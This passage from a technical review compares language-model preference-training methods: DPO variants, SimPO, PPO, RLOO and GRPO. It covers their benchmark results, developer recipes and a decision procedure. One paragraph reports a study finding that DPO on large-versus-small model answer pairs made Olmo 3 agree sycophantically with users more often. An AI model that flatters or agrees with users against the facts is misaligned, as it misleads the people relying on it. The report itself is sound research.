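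The curve for over-optimisation in PPO also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall as the KL divergence grows than they are for either formula.

Length accounts for only part of the decline. Smaller models and those with a tighter KL budget relied more on length in their implicit rewards. Correcting the loss for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised, perhaps more than before. More broadly, the researchers attribute the decline to the loss leaving the policy under-constrained, since many policies fit the same comparisons and continued training can move towards worse ones without any sign in the loss.

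### Letting β vary

If easy and hard pairs need different values of β, an obvious response is to adjust it during training. Wu and colleagues do this for each batch. Let $\bar M$ be the batch's average implicit reward margin and $M_0$ a moving average over earlier batches:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

With $\beta_0$ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the moving average gets β = 0.13. The method also favours pairs with typical margins, because very large margins may belong to trivial pairs and very negative ones to wrong labels. Adjusting β separately for each pair made training unstable. The formula reintroduces a dependence on scale, since α multiplies a margin in reward units. β becomes negative if a batch's average margin falls more than $1/\alpha$ below the moving average, so setting a minimum β is a sensible precaution.

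Lee and colleagues do choose β for each pair, in a method called ε-DPO. At each step they estimate how the policy would look if β were slightly lower or higher. They avoid training extra models by combining the scores that the policy and the reference model give each token. With $f_\theta$ and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for those scores, the estimates are

$$(1+\varepsilon) f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\mathrm{ref}} \;\;\text{for } \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad (1-\varepsilon) f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\mathrm{ref}} \;\;\text{for } \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

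If the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If the lead grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

If the policy were optimal for the current β, the estimate would be exact for whole answers, and the test would depend only on the sign of the implicit reward margin. Pairs that the policy orders correctly relative to the reference model would get a lower β, and misordered pairs a higher one. Lee and colleagues compute the estimate token by token, so this holds only approximately, but in their measurements, pairs that got a higher β did have smaller margins on average.

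β-DPO does the opposite, raising β when margins are large, yet both methods reportedly beat ordinary DPO. Their gains may therefore come from something other than matching β to the difficulty of each pair. In ε-DPO, the starting β can drift a long way. If ε is 0.01 and each batch lowers β for 70% of its pairs and raises it for 30%, β falls to 14% of its initial value after 500 steps. A larger ε made both the KL divergence and the win rate rise faster. The missing control is ordinary DPO with a β that declines on the same schedule.

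Another approach uses a reward model to set the strength for each pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes preference ranking optimisation, which multiplies the gap between answers' average log-probabilities by the difference in their rewards. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the loss ten times as sensitive to that gap, so the reward scale again becomes a setting to choose.

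### SimPO and a comparison of variants

SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

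where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is a margin that the preferred answer should exceed.

β has a different meaning here. In DPO it multiplies log-ratios of whole answers, which can reach tens of nats, whereas in SimPO it multiplies differences per token. If the preferred answer averages −1.0 nats per token and the rejected one −1.2, the difference is 0.2. At β = 0.1 that contributes only 0.02, too little to affect the pair's weight noticeably, and at β = 2 it contributes 0.4. SimPO therefore needs a β well above 1, and values from DPO don't transfer.

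The ratio γ/β is easier to interpret than γ alone because it is the difference per token, in nats, at which a pair's weight falls to one half. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that difference is 0.5 nats per token. Raising β to 10 without changing γ lowers it to 0.1, so it is better to keep the ratio fixed while tuning β.

Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but β no longer controls a penalty for diverging from that model, and the loss is no longer equivalent to KL-penalised RLHF. γ doesn't cap the difference between the answers' scores either. It only delays the point at which the gradient fades, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit the drift. Monitoring that drift still requires the original model, if only at checkpoints.

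Lee and colleagues compared these methods on UltraFeedback, starting from two instruction-tuned models. Judges were language models. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-adjusted win rates, and Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user prompts:

| Method | AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 26.0% | 12.6% | 22.3% |
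| DPO | 26.8% | 40.3% | 16.3% | 32.6% |
| IPO | 20.3% | 35.6% | 16.2% | 30.5% |
| β-DPO | – | 43.4% | – | – |
| SimPO | 32.1% | 44.7% | 21.0% | 33.8% |
| ε-DPO | 35.6% | 46.4% | 17.2% | 36.7% |

Only the ε-DPO results are new. Lee and colleagues took the others from earlier publications, so differences in tuning and evaluation may account for part of the gaps. The order also changes with the benchmark, and SimPO beats ε-DPO by almost 4 points on Arena-Hard with Mistral. IPO does worse than DPO in every column, so a loss with better theoretical control over drift doesn't necessarily produce better answers. In a separate test with Gemma-2-2B on the Anthropic dialogues, Lee and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence at all four values of β. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's, and this is stronger evidence than the table because the test takes divergence into account.

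## Choosing between PPO, critic-free methods and direct losses

Published comparisons disagree about whether PPO or DPO produces better answers. They differ in how carefully the researchers tuned each method, whether the training data came from the current policy, and which tasks were tested. The main studies don't report how much PPO and DPO results vary between random seeds, so they are better evidence about final quality than about stability.

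### DPO's original experiments

The first comparison favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Their sweep of 22 runs included PPO with target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, DPO with β between 0.05 and 5, and several simpler baselines. Every 100 steps they measured the true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

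PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy for a given reward and β, so PPO must have optimised the objective less well. The researchers had normalised PPO's rewards and tuned its other settings, so a badly scaled reward is an unlikely cause. But they tried only four target divergences, which is a small search for an algorithm with so many settings. The classifier also labelled the preference pairs, so DPO learned from labels that lacked the noise of human judgement.

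Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on summarising Reddit posts, starting both from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model with 6 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. With GPT-4 as the judge and each method at its best sampling temperature, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, although DPO's β had barely been tuned. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of cases. When GPT-4 judged the direct comparison, the winner depended on the wording of its instructions. DPO won 54% of the time when they mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't.

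The dialogue experiment is much weaker evidence, because Rafailov and colleagues did not train their own PPO model. They tested one published by a third party and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. DPO did about as well or better, but this doesn't show how it would compare with a competent PPO run.

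### PPO with better settings

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that PPO did badly in academic comparisons because of its settings. They added three changes one after another: normalised advantages, larger batches, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The dialogue figures in the table are Llama 2 7B's average scores from a separate reward model. The other columns give the share of APPS programming problems that CodeLlama-34B solved within five attempts.

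| Training | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Normalised advantages added | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Larger batches added | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Moving reference model added | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The plain version was nearly as good as the final one on dialogue, but on code it solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the starting model. The code reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so a few successes in a small batch could produce very large advantages. This may explain why normalisation helped so much on code. A constant scale factor probably isn't the whole explanation, because Adam would cancel most of its effect.

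With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on dialogue by a modest margin. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. That lead could easily be due to chance. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

The difference was far larger on CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and the starting model 15.2%. Iterative DPO, which trains on new pairs from the policy, solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none. After one epoch, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO but list only one learning rate, and a lower one might have prevented this failure. They trained PPO for 16 epochs on the code tasks and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on code, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of the gap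 between the two methods when both are well tuned.

Xu and colleagues state that PPO outperformed the other alignment methods in all cases, but their tables contain exceptions. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, PPO did slightly worse than the fine-tuned starting model. In a safety test with the original Llama, iterative DPO gave safe answers 100% of the time and PPO 98.6%, though PPO's answers were more helpful.

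The safety experiments show more clearly when DPO falls behind. With Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO reached a safety rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the preference dataset before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Leaving out pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs raised it to 99.9%, but the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

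On APPS, DPO also depended more than PPO on its starting model. With CodeLlama-13B, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from a fine-tuned one. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, provide the most careful comparison on general assistant tasks. They tuned both methods in pilot runs and then trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8:

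| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, with average DPO scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across all the preference datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried.

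In the table, PPO's lead over DPO is as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other. This suggests that DPO does not match PPO even when the preference data are good, although the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites this work as showing that it can.

However, a lead of 0.7 points is not much larger than the apparent variation between runs. When Ivison and colleagues trained PPO on UltraFeedback again to test training speed, with what they describe as the same set-up, the average score was 61.7 instead of 62.2. Repeating each method with several seeds would show how much of the lead is noise.

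PPO also took three days to train on UltraFeedback, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers accounted for over 95% of PPO's training time. Generating them for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours but lowered the average score to 61.1, compared with DPO's 61.0. PPO's advantage therefore nearly disappeared at roughly equal training time, even without counting the time to train the reward model. This comparison is rough because the researchers used two sizes of computing cluster.

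Ivison and colleagues found PPO stable without reward normalisation, even though their reward models had quite different output ranges. They did, however, whiten the advantages. The best β was lower with a 70-billion-parameter reward model than with a 13-billion-parameter one. They attribute this to the larger model being harder to exploit, but a difference in reward scale could also have contributed, because they did not normalise the rewards.

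Other changes did make PPO unstable. Training for more than one epoch sometimes caused a complete collapse, and making several passes over each batch destabilised training. The larger prompt batches also did so at first, because the critic's predictions were out of date by the time the policy used them. Recomputing the predictions for each minibatch fixed this.

PPO can also use prompts for which nobody has compared answers. With the 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on those school mathematics problems from 46% to 62%. But new prompts can also lower performance. Ivison and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model whose average score was 61.3 before PPO. PPO with the original prompts raised the score to 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. With the same reward model but a mixture containing more mathematics and coding prompts, the score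 after PPO was only 58.9.

### Fresh samples matter more than the critic

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its critic and its use of new answers from the policy, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of using new answers in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss throughout and changed only the source of the preference pairs. Offline training used a fixed dataset. In online training, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained on that same dataset chose the better one.

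The policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human judgement. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Tuning doesn't explain this, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, although earlier work had tuned that setting on summarisation.

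A wider range of answers doesn't fully explain the gap either. Offline training on all the pairs from an online run, in shuffled order, produced little improvement except on the Chatbot Arena data. Pairs written by the final, much stronger online policy hardly helped, but pairs similar to the starting policy's own answers did help. Light shuffling was harmless, which suggests that samples can be slightly out of date, so it is reasonable to generate new pairs in rounds instead of at every step.

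Iterative DPO beat DPO trained on fixed pairs in the REBEL experiments, and Hou and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO ended with nearly the same quality. Fresh samples therefore seem to matter more than a critic when the reward arrives only at the end of the answer. A team that already has a reward model could sensibly try iterative DPO or RLOO before PPO.

### What developers have chosen

Developers of open models adopted DPO early because it was easier to run. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on Tülu 2, found that DPO trained a 70-billion-parameter model stably without the engineering that PPO requires. The DPO-trained models wrote longer answers and did markedly worse on a multilingual test.

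Meta, which had used PPO for Llama 2, chose DPO for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. But in each round of training Meta mainly used recent preference data collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so its procedure had some of the advantages of online training over training on one fixed dataset.

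Meta also had to change DPO to keep training stable. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the loss. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at the same time. Another change kept the preferred answers from losing probability.

More recent open recipes combine direct losses with reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The institute used GRPO for the last stage of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with 16 answers per prompt and β = 0.1. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) notes that the change to GRPO removed the need for a reward model, presumably because GRPO has no critic to initialise from one.

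The order of training stages isn't settled. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open Swiss model, as supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes a version that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Olmo 3 also illustrates a risk of choosing pairs by a simple rule. In 125,000 of its DPO pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophancy than training only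 on the large-versus-small pairs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable recipes for their current flagship models. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT and Claude were products of PPO, but that claim refers to early versions. The open recipes therefore show what works for teams that publish their methods, and the largest developers may use different ones.

### Comparisons at equal compute

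Recent comparisons that match compute stay mostly within one family of methods. *VERPO* (2026) compared four reinforcement learning and self-distillation methods, which did not include PPO or DPO, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at about 10.6 GPU-hours per task. GRPO averaged 47.9% and the paper's new method 50.3%. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares iterative preference methods at nearly equal GPU-hours, with a single run of each.

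*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) shows how much the training-time budget can affect such a comparison. After 1.5 hours of training on Mistral 7B, the paper's own direct loss, GAPO, had a length-adjusted win rate of 31.5%, compared with 28.4% for α-DPO, a DPO variant. α-DPO reached 32.3% when it finished its epoch after about 2.3 hours. A short time limit can understate the performance of a method whose learning-rate schedule hasn't finished.

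Practical guides still rank the families by stability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, rates PPO low, GRPO medium and DPO high. That fits the collapses Ivison and colleagues saw with PPO, but stable training doesn't guarantee a usable model, as the DPO model that solved no CodeContest problems shows.

### A decision procedure

**The choice depends first on what can judge a new answer.** If a program can check answers reliably, reinforcement learning on its results is the better option, and a critic-free method is the simplest choice. If people's preferences are the only guide, the choice depends on whether a reward model trained on them also works on the current policy's answers. To test this, people can compare a few hundred pairs of those answers, which shows how often the reward model agrees with them. If it agrees much less often than people agree with one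 another, fresh samples will mostly give the policy more errors to exploit, and DPO on the existing pairs is safer.

If other models wrote the preference pairs, it is worth fine-tuning the policy on the preferred answers before running DPO. Rafailov and colleagues did this when they had no suitable starting model, and it made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' safety tests.

**The next step is to work out how many complete runs the budget allows.** One PPO run and its reward model take about as long as nine DPO runs, based on the timings Ivison and colleagues report. The table is based on a compute budget that has to cover tuning, repeated seeds and the final run.

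| Available data and compute | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs, but no reliable way to score new answers | DPO on the existing pairs |
| A reliable reward model and compute for occasional sampling | DPO on new pairs, in two or more rounds |
| A reliable reward model and compute for several runs with constant sampling | RLOO |
| The same, plus rewards within the answer or a PPO set-up that already works | PPO |
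| A program that checks answers | RLOO or GRPO without the division by each prompt's standard deviation |

Memory may rule out some options. RLOO with a reward model needs one fewer model than PPO. DPO needs only two models, or one if the reference model's log-probabilities for the dataset are saved beforehand.

**Results should be compared with a simple alternative before they are trusted.** One option is to sample several answers from the starting model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If a trained policy can't beat that, the training may not be worthwhile, unless the extra sampling would be too slow in use. A fair comparison between methods uses similar KL divergence and answer length, the same tuning budget for each, and at least three seeds.

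Even with an independent judge, one benchmark isn't enough. When Ivison and colleagues trained PPO for three epochs, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, while scores for precise instruction following peaked after half an epoch and those for mathematics after one. The number of test prompts also matters, because with 500 prompts per method, win rates of 61% and 57% differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

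### A worked case

The figures in this case are invented. A team has an 8-billion-parameter customer-support model, 1,000 GPU-hours, and 20,000 pairs of answers that an older model wrote and humans compared. A DPO run takes 40 GPU-hours, an RLOO run 300 and a PPO run 400. Training a reward model takes 40 GPU-hours, and generating and scoring new answers for one round of DPO takes 30.

A reward model and two PPO runs would use 840 GPU-hours, which would leave too little compute for proper tuning. The team therefore fine-tunes the model on the preferred answers, which takes 10 GPU-hours, and runs DPO with two learning rates and two values of β. The DPO runs take 160 GPU-hours. The best DPO model beats the fine-tuned one in 56% of 500 comparisons.

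The team then trains a reward model and has labellers compare 300 pairs of the DPO model's own answers. The reward model agrees with the labellers 71% of the time, close to the 74% rate at which the labellers agree with one another, so the reward model is good enough to label new pairs. A second round of DPO with three seeds gives win rates of 61%, 62% and 64% against the same fine-tuned model. The work so far has used 360 GPU-hours.

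The remaining budget allows two RLOO runs, which reach win rates of 62% and 65%. Their average is 1.2 points higher than that of the three DPO runs, but the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and the RLOO answers are a third longer. The team keeps the DPO model with the 62% win rate because it stayed closest to the reference model and did best on a separate test of refund rules.

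If the assistant's job were to write database queries, the team could run each query and compare its output with the correct result. This would provide a reliable reward without a reward model, so RLOO would be the better place to start.
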